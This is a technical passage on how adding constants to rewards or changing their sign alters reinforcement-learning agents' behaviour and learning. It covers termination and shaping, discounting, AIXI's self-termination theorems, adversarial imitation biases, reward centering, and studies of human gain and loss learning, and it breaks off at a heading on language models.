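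The pole-balancing task from Sutton and Barto shows how easily a designer could make this mistake. In the episodic version, each step with the pole upright earns +1. If we subtract 1 from each reward, every policy returns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. If we subtract 2, each step earns −1 and the best policy is to drop the pole immediately. Their other version also uses penalties, but it works because scoring continues into the next attempt after a fall, so the agent can't escape future penalties by falling.

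### Paying the offset after the end

The agent's choice changed because the offset stopped at the end of the episode. To fix this, the designer can treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves, and add the offset to the reward there on every step forever. The agent then receives the same offset whether it ends the episode or continues.

A program can account for those extra steps without simulating them by adding c to the reward on each ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the final one. The final amount combines the c for that step with the extra steps' total, γc/(1 − γ), discounted to the final step. With an offset of 0.2, the final step gains 2, so leaving at once gives a return of 3, against 2 for staying forever. The gap is 1, as it was before the offset. With an offset of −0.2, the hole gives a return of −3 and an exit 13 steps away gives 0.28 − 2 = −1.72, so the agent walks to the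 exit.

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, gives the same rule. Suppose the potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state except the final ones, where it must be 0. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the potential in non-final states is −2. Shaping then adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to the reward for an ordinary step and 0 + 2 = 2 to the reward for the final step. The larger addition at the end keeps the best policies unchanged.

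A constant potential can still cause trouble during training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a potential gives every ending a large bonus or penalty. A learner that has barely explored may then try to finish anywhere, or avoid finishing at all, before it learns which endings are good.

The repair also needs γ below 1, since the offsets after the end would otherwise add up to infinity. In a task with a time limit and no discounting, the designer can add the offset for each remaining step. An agent that finishes after 5 of 20 steps would then receive another 15c.

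Not every offset needs repairing. The −1 per step in the corridor task may represent the owner's time, which the robot stops using up when it leaves. In that case, the designer should let the penalty stop and check instead that bad endings are penalized heavily enough. In the example with the hole, a reward of −2 for falling in would be enough at any distance, because the offset would bring the penalty for the fall to 2.2, while the total penalty for walking can never exceed 2.

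### Goals that discounting hides

An agent can also fail to finish when every cost is genuine and ending is free. Georgiev and colleagues give an example in which a robot moves along six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, and a robot that tries to move left from 0 stays there. Going straight from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the left wall forever costs 1 per step, so the total cost is infinite without discounting.

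With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing against the wall costs only 10. The trip to the goal costs

1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4 + 0.6561 × 5 ≈ 11.43

so the best policy never reaches the goal. Discounting puts a ceiling on any steady loss, and a goal that costs more than the ceiling isn't worth reaching. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 solves the problem here, since the wall then costs 20 and the trip about 13.1, but a longer or steeper row of positions would bring it back.

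Designers can avoid both discounting and a true ending by restarting the robot each time it reaches the goal and minimising its average cost per step. Adding an offset to every step then doesn't change which behaviour is best, as in any task that never ends. However, the robot now needs a bonus for each arrival, and Georgiev and colleagues prove that this bonus can be too large as well as too small. Suppose that a careful route takes 8 steps and costs 8 in total, a rough shortcut takes 4 steps and costs 12, and the robot can also circle in a quiet corner for 0.5 per step. For a single trip, the careful route is best. With a bonus of 2, the careful route averages (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 per step, which is more than the 0.5 for circling, so the robot circles. With a bonus of 20, the careful route averages −1.5 but the shortcut averages −2, so the robot takes the shortcut to collect the bonus more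 often. The careful route is best only with a bonus between 4 and 16.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that designers should state costs in physical units or money, which they call truecost, instead of adjusting numbers until the robot behaves as intended. This is good advice for a robot that uses time and energy, but it helps less with tasks such as writing a cheerful story, where no instrument measures what the designer cares about.

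### Why a universal agent may seek its own end

The same arithmetic applies to Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. Some of the programs it considers as possible environments stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.7 to a light and 0.2 to darkness, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

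*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. It proves that the agent gives every policy exactly the value it would have if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. This 0 comes from the formula for expected reward rather than from anyone's choice. The formula multiplies each possible reward by its probability, so the missing 0.1 contributes nothing.

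Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The theorems hold because dying is worth 0, while some other action is worth more in the first case and every other action is worth less in the second. For example, if life is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, life is worth −0.7 and the agent takes a fatal action if it can.

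The theorems assume that rewards are bounded, that the agent always has some action whose value isn't 0, and that death keeps its implicit reward of 0. The effect disappears if the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward along with the others. The second theorem requires strictly negative rewards, because an agent that could live on a steady reward of 0 would be indifferent between that and dying.

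Non-negative rewards give an agent no reason to choose certain death, but they don't stop it from risking death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can make it take a risk it would otherwise avoid, even if the rewards stay positive. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later one by half the previous weight. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, always playing safe is worth 0.4 and always taking the risk is worth about 0.47, so the agent prefers the risk.

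AIXI itself doesn't know its environment, and Martin and colleagues show that it lowers its estimate of the danger as it survives. Suppose it starts with even odds between a safe world and one that kills it with a probability of 10% at each step. If it survives 20 steps, the odds are 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 8 to 1, in favour of the safe world. Only its own death would be strong evidence for the deadly world, and it can't learn from that. The longer it survives, the less weight its own death has in its decisions, even if the danger is real. Avoiding a cliff, however, gives it no evidence about whether the fall would kill it.

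Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent built this way would try to shut itself down as soon as it could, before it became dangerous. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, since someone has to give it a way to destroy itself without harming anyone else.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in these results represents death. It could equally represent ignorance, because a program that stops predicting may have failed as a theory while the agent is still alive. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. Even if it does, they note, a designer who allows more general utility functions has to choose a value for histories that end, and it need not be 0. The interpretation affects the result, because an agent that assumed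 the worst about the missing probability would avoid it whether rewards ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. It would fill in the missing rewards with zeros in the first case and with −1s in the second.

### A zero for comparing agents across tasks

Within one task that never ends, the zero is arbitrary. But adding up an agent's results over many tasks requires a common zero, because an offset in one task would change the total. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a total as a measure of intelligence. It sums the agent's expected total reward in every suitable computable environment, weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

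Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards from 0 to 1. An agent that ignores its rewards and always presses the left button gets a positive score under this rule, because some environments happen to reward that button. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards from −1 to 1, so every environment has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. If pressing left earns a total of 1 in one environment, it earns −1 in the mirror image, and the two results cancel. An agent that ignores reward therefore scores exactly 0. An agent altered to mistake rewards for penalties, and penalties for rewards, gets the negative of its original score.

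The cancellation requires an environment and its mirror image to have the same weight, and whether they do depends on the programming language used to measure K. If their shortest programs have 10 and 12 bits, the weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, and the agent that always presses left keeps a positive remainder. Alexander and Hutter prove that a suitable language exists by constructing one. Each program in it must begin with the keyword POS or NEG, and switching the keyword reverses every reward without changing the program's length.

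The theorem applies to measures with this symmetry, but other measures are possible. In another programming language, a short program that gives every agent a total of +1 could dominate the sum, and then every agent would have positive intelligence. Alexander and Hutter argue for symmetry because an agent shouldn't earn credit through luck. They also accept the absolute value of the score as an equally valid measure of a different ability, which is to push the total consistently in either direction, much as getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test requires knowing the answers.

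### Imitators that loop or quit

The problems in the exit and hole examples also occur in practice, when a program computes the reward and nobody has considered its sign. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Its users must choose a formula that turns D into a reward, and the common formulas differ in sign.

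| Form | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral | log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rank a single step the same way. But programs usually give no reward after an episode ends, so the positive form encourages the agent to keep going and the negative form encourages it to stop. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias with an example of three states. The expert walks from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An imitator takes the same route but goes back once from the second state to the first before reaching the goal. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of the steps for both, so D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the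 imitator's, so D is 2/3. The step back never appears in the expert's recordings, so D is 0 and the positive form gives it no reward.

With base-10 logarithms, the positive form gives a reward of 0.30 for the walk and 0.48 for the step to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour, so the imitator can get a higher return than the expert by doing the task worse.

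Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias and the opposite tendency under negative rewards termination bias. They consider a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. At the last step before the goal, finishing earns R. An agent that instead alternates between a wrong action and a right one earns 0, γR, 0, γ³R and so on, for a total of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping earns at least as much as finishing when γ is 0.618 or more, and 4.7 times as much when γ is 0.9.

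They then tested the reward forms on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, and in DoorKey the agent must first unlock a door. In the other three tasks, a mistake can also end the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, it must reach a goal without touching lava. The expert was a trained policy that supplied 1,000 runs of about ten steps each. The success rates come from 60 test runs per task, 20 for each of three training runs.

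| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The agents with positive rewards kept going until the time limit. The agents in the third row learned nothing from the expert, because they received the same penalty on every step. They still solved Empty every time, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. An engineer who tested a new imitation method only on Empty could conclude that it imitates well when it only teaches the agent to end the episode.

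The fourth row is a version of the repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. They let the discriminator also score the state after the end, so the agent keeps receiving a learned reward. They also tried adding the discounted total of these rewards at the final step, but found this much less stable. The repair removes the general preference for or against ending. Jena and colleagues argue that it doesn't distinguish one ending from another, because every episode finishes in the same artificial state, so opening the wrong door can look almost as good as opening the right one. They tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original, so their results are stronger evidence against the idea than against the original program.

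The difference between 3% and 100% in Empty is far too large to be chance. In GoToDoor, the neutral form led the negative one by two or three test runs out of 60, and three training runs are too few to rank the forms.

### Evidence that positive rewards work

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found almost the reverse when it compared eight reward forms on six simulated robots, with five expert recordings per robot. The table shows four of the forms, with returns scaled so that a score near 1 means the policy roughly matches the expert.

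| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Negative | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Exponential, eᴰ | 1.11 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought and that the bias towards ending episodes is much more common. But the positive form may succeed on four of the robots because of its survival bias. These robots can end an episode early by falling over, so a bias towards survival is a bias towards staying upright, which is a large part of the task. The other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, run for a fixed number of steps in the standard versions, and every form in the table works on them, as expected from the arithmetic of offsets.

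The exponential form supports this reading. Its reward is always between 1 and 2.72, so even a step that looks nothing like the expert's gets 1. Wang suspects that this guaranteed reward harms learning early on. Another form in the experiment uses D itself, which is between 0 and 1, as the reward, and it scored at least 0.89 on all six robots. A positive sign is therefore not enough, and too large a reward for survival can obscure the difference between standing and walking.

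The neutral form can give rewards of either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues explain that nearly all of them are negative at the start of training, because the discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert and D is therefore low. The agent may then learn to fall before it learns to walk. Wang's results also depend on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the neutral form did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which reuses stored experience. An engineer can't tell from the formula alone which way a learned reward will push the agent, and has to measure it.

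### A pair of tasks for finding the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for this in its suite of small diagnostic tasks. The agent moves back and forth between two states and can end the episode by leaving from the second. A run takes two steps if the agent leaves at the first opportunity and ten if it never leaves. In one version, EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should stay. In the other, EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should leave. The versions differ only by an offset of 2 in the reward. If every run lasted ten steps, all policies would earn the same total reward within each version.

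A method biased toward long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second, and a method biased toward short episodes does the reverse. Only a method that has learned the expert's goal does well on both. Freire and colleagues ran each method 15 times on each task and included three publicly available programs for GAIL. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three were supposed to implement the same algorithm, so the results of a published comparison on tasks of variable length could depend on which program the researchers used.

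A method that learns its reward from comparisons gave the most erratic results, with some runs matching the expert and others no better than random. The program compared pieces of behaviour of equal length, and in these tasks all such pieces have the same true total. The comparisons therefore gave no information about the reward, and the agent kept whatever reward the untrained network happened to produce. It stayed when that reward was positive and left when it was negative. To fix the zero in a task like this, the engineer has to ask people to compare whole runs of different lengths, or set the value of ending by hand.

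## How gains and losses change learning

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but it can still determine whether a learner finds that policy. Suppose a robot works without a break, with γ = 0.99, and in its current state cleaning is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3. If the owner adds 1 to every reward, every value rises by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the actions are now worth 103.5 and 103, still 0.5 apart. But a 1% error in an estimate is now about 1, twice the gap the robot needs to detect.

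Neural networks usually start with value estimates near 0, so the robot's network also has to learn the extra 100. It can't do this in one step, because the target for each update depends on the network's own estimate for the next state, which is also too low. Even if every update moved the estimates for all states fully to their targets, the network would have learned only 63 of the 100 after 100 updates. In practice the robot visits some states more than others, so for a while a state can have a high estimate just because the robot often goes there.

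### An offset as a first guess

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, describe this effect as a change in the learner's initial estimates. Adding b to every reward and starting all estimates at 0 is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and starting all estimates at −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate at 100. Whatever the learner tries then turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to something it hasn't tried.

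For example, a robot repeatedly chooses between two corridors. The left one gives a reward of 0.3 and the right one 0.5, and only the immediate reward counts. The robot starts with estimates of 0, always takes the corridor with the higher estimate, and goes left if they are tied. After each trip, it moves that corridor's estimate halfway toward the reward it received. The first trip raises the left estimate to 0.15, while the right estimate is still 0, so the robot goes left forever. If the owner subtracts 1 from both rewards before the robot starts, the first trip lowers the left estimate to −0.35. The robot then tries the right corridor, and after two trips down each, it stays with the right one.

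Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a maze where the agent earned +1 only for reaching the far corner. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In large mazes, Q-learning with a negative shift found the goal sooner than Q-learning that explored at random, but the shift made little difference in small mazes. Because an episode ends at the goal, a negative shift also penalizes longer episodes, so exploration may not explain the whole improvement.

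Sun and colleagues' clearest comparison of gains with losses used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or push an object. The usual reward is −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 when it does. When they changed this to 0 and +1, the arm learned far more slowly, although the change only adds 1 to every reward. They ran each version only four times.

On Humanoid, a task where a simulated robot learns to walk, subtracting 5 from every reward raised the final score by 60%, and adding 5 lowered it. Well-trained agents earn about 5 per step, so the subtraction also brings their rewards close to 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having smaller values to learn rather than from extra exploration.

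The same reasoning explains how a bonus for curiosity can discourage exploration. Random network distillation gives the agent extra reward in unfamiliar states. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus is about 1 everywhere and acts as a positive offset. In five exploration tasks, DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did worse with the bonus than without it. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the bonus never rose above 0, DQN did better with the bonus than without it. Constants between 1 and 2.5 worked well, but much larger ones made the agent explore too much and learn more slowly.

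A positive shift makes the learner cautious, because actions it has tried soon look better than actions it hasn't. This helps when a program has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't check whether an untried action is as good as it seems. With 10,000 recorded steps per task, adding a constant improved two established methods for learning from recordings, and subtracting a constant made them worse. Adding 8 was usually enough, but the best constant ranged from 1 for one set of recordings of a hopping robot to 50 for a set of a walking robot. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

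Another experiment avoids choosing a single offset by training three value networks on the same experience, with offsets of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picking one network at random to guide the policy. This method outperformed TD3, the algorithm it builds on, in all five simulated robot tasks.

The equivalence between offsets and first guesses, like Wiewiora's result on shaping, is not exact for neural networks. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so an untried action may not keep its initial value. Sun and colleagues assume that some sufficiently unfamiliar actions keep their initial values.

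### Subtracting the average

A learner can also estimate the common part of its rewards and remove it. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract a running estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward before computing the prediction error:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(next state) − V(state)

The prediction error then updates both the value and the average:

V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

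R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here α is the step size for the values, and η sets how fast the average adapts relative to them. If outcomes are repeatedly better than predicted, the estimated average rises along with the values.

One of their examples shows how much this removes. An agent moves in a loop from A to B to C and back to A, earning 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the other two, so its average reward is 1 per step.

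| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

The ordinary values grow about tenfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but the differences between states hardly change. The centred values consist almost entirely of those differences.

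Averaging the rewards an agent has received fails to estimate a policy's average reward per step when the agent collected the data with a different policy. In a small test with seven states, the policy under study earned 0.25 per step on average, but the policy collecting the data spent more time near the larger reward. The simple average settled at about 0.5, while the estimate based on prediction errors came much closer to 0.25.

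In the main experiment, an agent managed a queue of jobs, accepting or rejecting each one depending on its priority and the number of free servers. It received a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job and 0 for rejecting one. With γ = 0.99, ordinary Q-learning learned values of about 268 for the states it visited late in training, compared with 0.42 for Q-learning with centering. With γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434 and 0.51.

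Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task. To compare the results fairly, they subtracted the same number from the rewards the agents earned. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently in the five versions, but with centering it learned at nearly the same rate in all of them.

They restrict the method to continuing tasks, because subtracting a constant can change the best policy when an episode can end.

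### Adding 100 to every reward

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested much larger offsets on harder problems. They adapted simulated robot tasks to run indefinitely, some with a penalty each time the robot fell and had to start again. They trained four common algorithms on 15 such tasks, with ten runs for each combination, then repeated the training with 100 added to every reward.

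They subtracted the 100 again and then measured how far each result exceeded that of a policy that acts at random. Of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, 59 got worse with the offset, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. In 13 combinations, the trained policy did worse than the random one. On a swimming task, PPO lost 99% of its advantage over the random policy. Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects, which suggests that with offsets this large, the size matters more than the sign.

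Centering made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. It also helped on the original tasks, but the average improvement overstates how much. For SAC, one of the four algorithms, the average improvement over the 15 robot tasks was 158%, mostly because of a 2,273% gain on the swimming task. The average over the other 14 was 7%. On six Atari games, centering improved DQN by 11% on average.

Naik and colleagues found that centering rewards prevented high discount factors from harming performance. Wan and colleagues later found that, on their larger tasks, performance still fell as the discount factor γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering. Engineers who center rewards therefore still need to choose the discount factor carefully.

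### Separating sign from sparsity

Experiments that compare positive and negative rewards often change something else too. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained programs to defend simulated networks of 2 to 50 computers. At each step, a program could scan the network, restore a computer or, in some experiments, place a decoy. They judged every program by the average number of compromised computers per step, whatever reward it had trained on.

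With PPO, defenders that received +1 whenever no machine was compromised averaged 2.69 compromised machines, while defenders that received −1 for each compromised machine averaged 6.29. This result alone doesn't show that agents learn better from gains than from losses, because the two rewards also differ in sparsity. The first is given only when the whole network is clean, while the second is dense and counts every compromised machine.

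Bates and colleagues separated the two explanations on a network of ten machines. They subtracted 1 from the sparse reward, so a clean network earned 0 and any other earned −1. They also added 10 to the dense reward, so the defender earned +1 for each clean machine. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so neither change affected which policy was best. The table shows the average number of compromised machines over 25 training runs when decoys were available.

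| Reward | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, +1 or 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sparse, 0 or −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Dense, positive | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |
| Dense, negative | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |

The reward's density had a large effect and its sign had little, though this pattern was less consistent without decoys. In those runs, when the defender moved first, both dense rewards did better on average than either sparse one, but the negative sparse reward produced 20 optimal runs out of 25, compared with 10 for the positive version.

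The sparse reward probably works here because the defender encounters it often. Each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so an untrained defender already earns some reward and can learn to keep earning it. Another sparse reward, −1 only when every machine was compromised, gave the worst average, at 10.29 machines. As the defender improves, it receives that penalty less often, until it has almost nothing left to learn from. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

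When they tried more offsets on the sparse reward, the results at first depended heavily on the offset. They traced this to the PPO program, which combined the value and policy updates and shrank both by the same factor if their combined length exceeded a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy update has a length of 0.3, and the value update, at right angles to it, has a length of 3. The program shrinks both to about a sixth of their length, which leaves 0.05 for the policy. An offset makes the value errors larger, so it can slow the policy's learning even though it gives the policy nothing new to learn.

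Most of the differences disappeared after the researchers gave the values and the policy separate networks and limits, and tuned the settings further. Without decoys, offsets from −1.5 to +0.5 gave almost identical results. In the hardest setting, with decoys and a random order of moves, the defenders averaged 2.0 to 2.7 compromised machines with offsets from −1 to +0.5, but 5.0 with an offset of −1.5.

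These results don't contradict Sun and colleagues as much as they seem to. Q-learning chooses actions by comparing value estimates, so high initial estimates directly affect which actions it tries. PPO samples actions from its policy and uses values mainly as a baseline. Bates and colleagues tested the effect of reward sign only with PPO. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier result in which penalties also helped a PPO-based learner, so the type of algorithm may not fully explain the difference.

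### Learning from a loss that doesn't come

In these experiments the learner receives penalties throughout training. Avoidance is harder to explain, because a successful learner receives no penalty at all. Suppose a tone warns a rat that a shock, with a reward of −1, will follow unless it jumps over a barrier. After several shocks, the rat's value for the tone is −1. When it first jumps in time, nothing happens and the trial ends. The prediction error is

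δ = 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1

An unexpected reward of +1 would produce the same error and strengthen jumping in the same way. Psychologists had a similar idea long before reinforcement learning. In O. H. Mowrer's 1947 two-factor theory, an animal first learns to fear the warning, and relief from that fear then reinforces the escape.

If the rat corrects half the error each time it jumps, the value of the tone rises from −1 to −0.5 and then to −0.25, and by the tenth jump the error is only 0.002. The relief that taught the rat to jump has almost gone by then. This makes it puzzling that dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped, as Richard Solomon and his colleagues found in the 1950s.

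When a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food stops, it expects +1 and gets 0, and the error of −1 weakens the habit. If a rat has learned to jump to avoid a shock and the experimenter disconnects the shock, the rat notices no change, because it never received a shock when it jumped. Its error stays near 0. In an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, an error of 0 changes nothing, so the habit remains.

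An algorithm that keeps separate values for actions produces the same behaviour for a different reason. It still has a value of −1 for staying and 0 for jumping, and it can correct the −1 only by staying. A learner that sometimes acts at random, or that finds the barrier too high to jump, will eventually stay and find out that the danger has passed.

### How people learn to avoid losses

People face a version of this problem whenever the best available result is that nothing happens. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) had volunteers choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols. Each choice won half a euro or nothing in some pairs, and lost half a euro or nothing in others. The better symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time, and the other symbol did so 25% of the time. The volunteers learned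 to avoid losses about as well as they learned to win.

Palminteri and colleagues explained this with a learner that also estimates the average value of each pair and compares every result with that average. If a losing pair averages −0.25, losing nothing counts as +0.25, and if a winning pair averages +0.25, winning nothing counts as −0.25. This resembles reward centering, but with a separate average for each situation.

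The model predicts that people will prefer the better symbol in a losing pair to the worse symbol in a winning pair, even though the first loses 0.125 euros on average and the second earns 0.125. The model values each symbol relative to its own pair, which makes the first worth +0.125 and the second −0.125. In a test after the learning phase, volunteers did tend to prefer the losing symbol, particularly when they had earlier been shown what the symbol they didn't choose would have paid. A method that helps people learn within each situation can thus mislead them when they compare options across situations.

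Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning at the cost of irrational preferences*, varied both the size of the stakes and whether people stood to gain or lose. They again found that people judged results relative to the situation, but their best model also rescaled each result by the range of possible results. People then learned almost as much from small stakes as from large ones.

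In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) challenged this explanation. They proposed that people combine the money with an internal reward for reaching a goal, such as obtaining the better of two possible results. Across seven studies, including data published by others, their model explained people's choices as well as range adaptation did, or better. People's preferences depend on context, but the experiments don't settle whether this comes from subtracting an average or from meeting a goal.

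### Keeping gains and losses apart

Some researchers build systems that learn about gains and losses separately, partly because animals seem to process them through different but interacting brain pathways. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, describe a line of such systems that began with an architecture called MaxPain. It splits each reward R into two parts:

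r⁺ = max(R, 0) and r⁻ = min(R, 0)

The agent splits each reward into a gain and a loss, so +3 becomes +3 and 0, while −2 becomes 0 and −2. One value function, Q⁺, learns from the gains and another, Q⁻, learns from the losses.

The gain side of MaxPain calculates values as if the agent will choose the best next action, as Q-learning does, while the loss side calculates them as if it will choose the worst. Suppose a robot stands beside a hole, where falling in gives a reward of −10 and walking past gives 0. Q-learning gives this spot a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the loss side gives −9 to the step that leads to the spot and −8.1 to the step before that. The penalty spreads to states well away from the hole, which may keep an inexperienced robot out of trouble but may also make it avoid a safe path.

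To choose an action, the system combines a goal-seeking policy with a pain-avoiding one:

policy = w × goal-seeking + (1 − w) × pain-avoiding

The weight w can be fixed or can change as the robot learns. In earlier versions, the two policies developed largely independently and were combined mainly at this stage. Suppose a short, dangerous route has a Q⁺ of 5 and a Q⁻ of −4, and a detour has a Q⁺ of 4 and a Q⁻ of 0. If each policy weights actions by the exponential of their values, the goal-seeking policy takes the short route 73% of the time and the pain-avoiding policy takes it 2% of the time. With w = 0.5, the robot takes the short route 37% of the time.

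Wang and Uchibe's version, klDMP, lets each policy influence the other during learning. The goal-seeking policy starts from the pain-avoiding policy's action probabilities and adjusts them by Q⁺. In the example, this cuts its chance of taking the short route from 73% to about 5%. The loss values give more weight to dangers that the goal-seeking policy is likely to meet. If that policy steps into the hole only 1% of the time, the spot beside the hole gets a loss value of about −5.4 before discounting, compared with −9.3 if both actions were equally likely.

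This mutual influence can make the system too certain too soon. With the values in the route example, each further exchange between the policies would divide the odds of taking the short route by about 20, even if the values were early guesses. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each policy with a uniform one before passing it to the other side. They tested klDMP in a grid world and on a simulated wheeled robot that had to navigate without collisions. klDMP's main advantage over DQN, the previous system in the MaxPain line and an entropy-based variant of Q-learning was safety. It also learned more steadily than they did and was competitive with them at reaching goals.

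Separate channels also allow different learning rules for gains and losses. *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an update that grows stronger as a value approaches its upper limit. This limit is known for losses, because penalties alone can never add up to more than 0. The new part of the update is about 0.11 when the estimated loss improves from −10 to −9, but 0.69 when it improves from −2 to −1. The learner therefore keeps reducing small losses after it has removed the large ones. In simulations the method continued to reduce penalties throughout training, and a real robot that learned to turn a valve succeeded more often with it.

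Combining gains and losses into a single value loses information that both kinds of system keep. Ignoring discounting, a room where a robot can expect to gain 10 and later lose 10 has the same total value as an empty room. A robot that stores expected gains and losses separately can tell the two rooms apart. If its owner loads it with glassware, the owner can lower w to make it more careful without retraining it on the rooms.

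The split only works if the designer sends gains and losses separately. If the robot gains 3 for progress and loses 2 for a collision in the same step, and the program adds these up first, the loss side receives 0 and never learns about the collision. Adding a constant to every reward also matters more than it does when the agent learns a single value. If every penalty is −1 and the designer adds 1 to all rewards, the loss side receives only zeros, even in a task that never ends.

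## Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones in language models

Engineers who train language models on maths and code can also treat gains and losses separately, because an automatic check marks every answer right or wrong. They can make the right answers more likely, make the wrong ones less likely, or do both. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained models on only one kind of answer, or weighted the two kinds unequally, to find out what each contributes.

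### From a mark to an update

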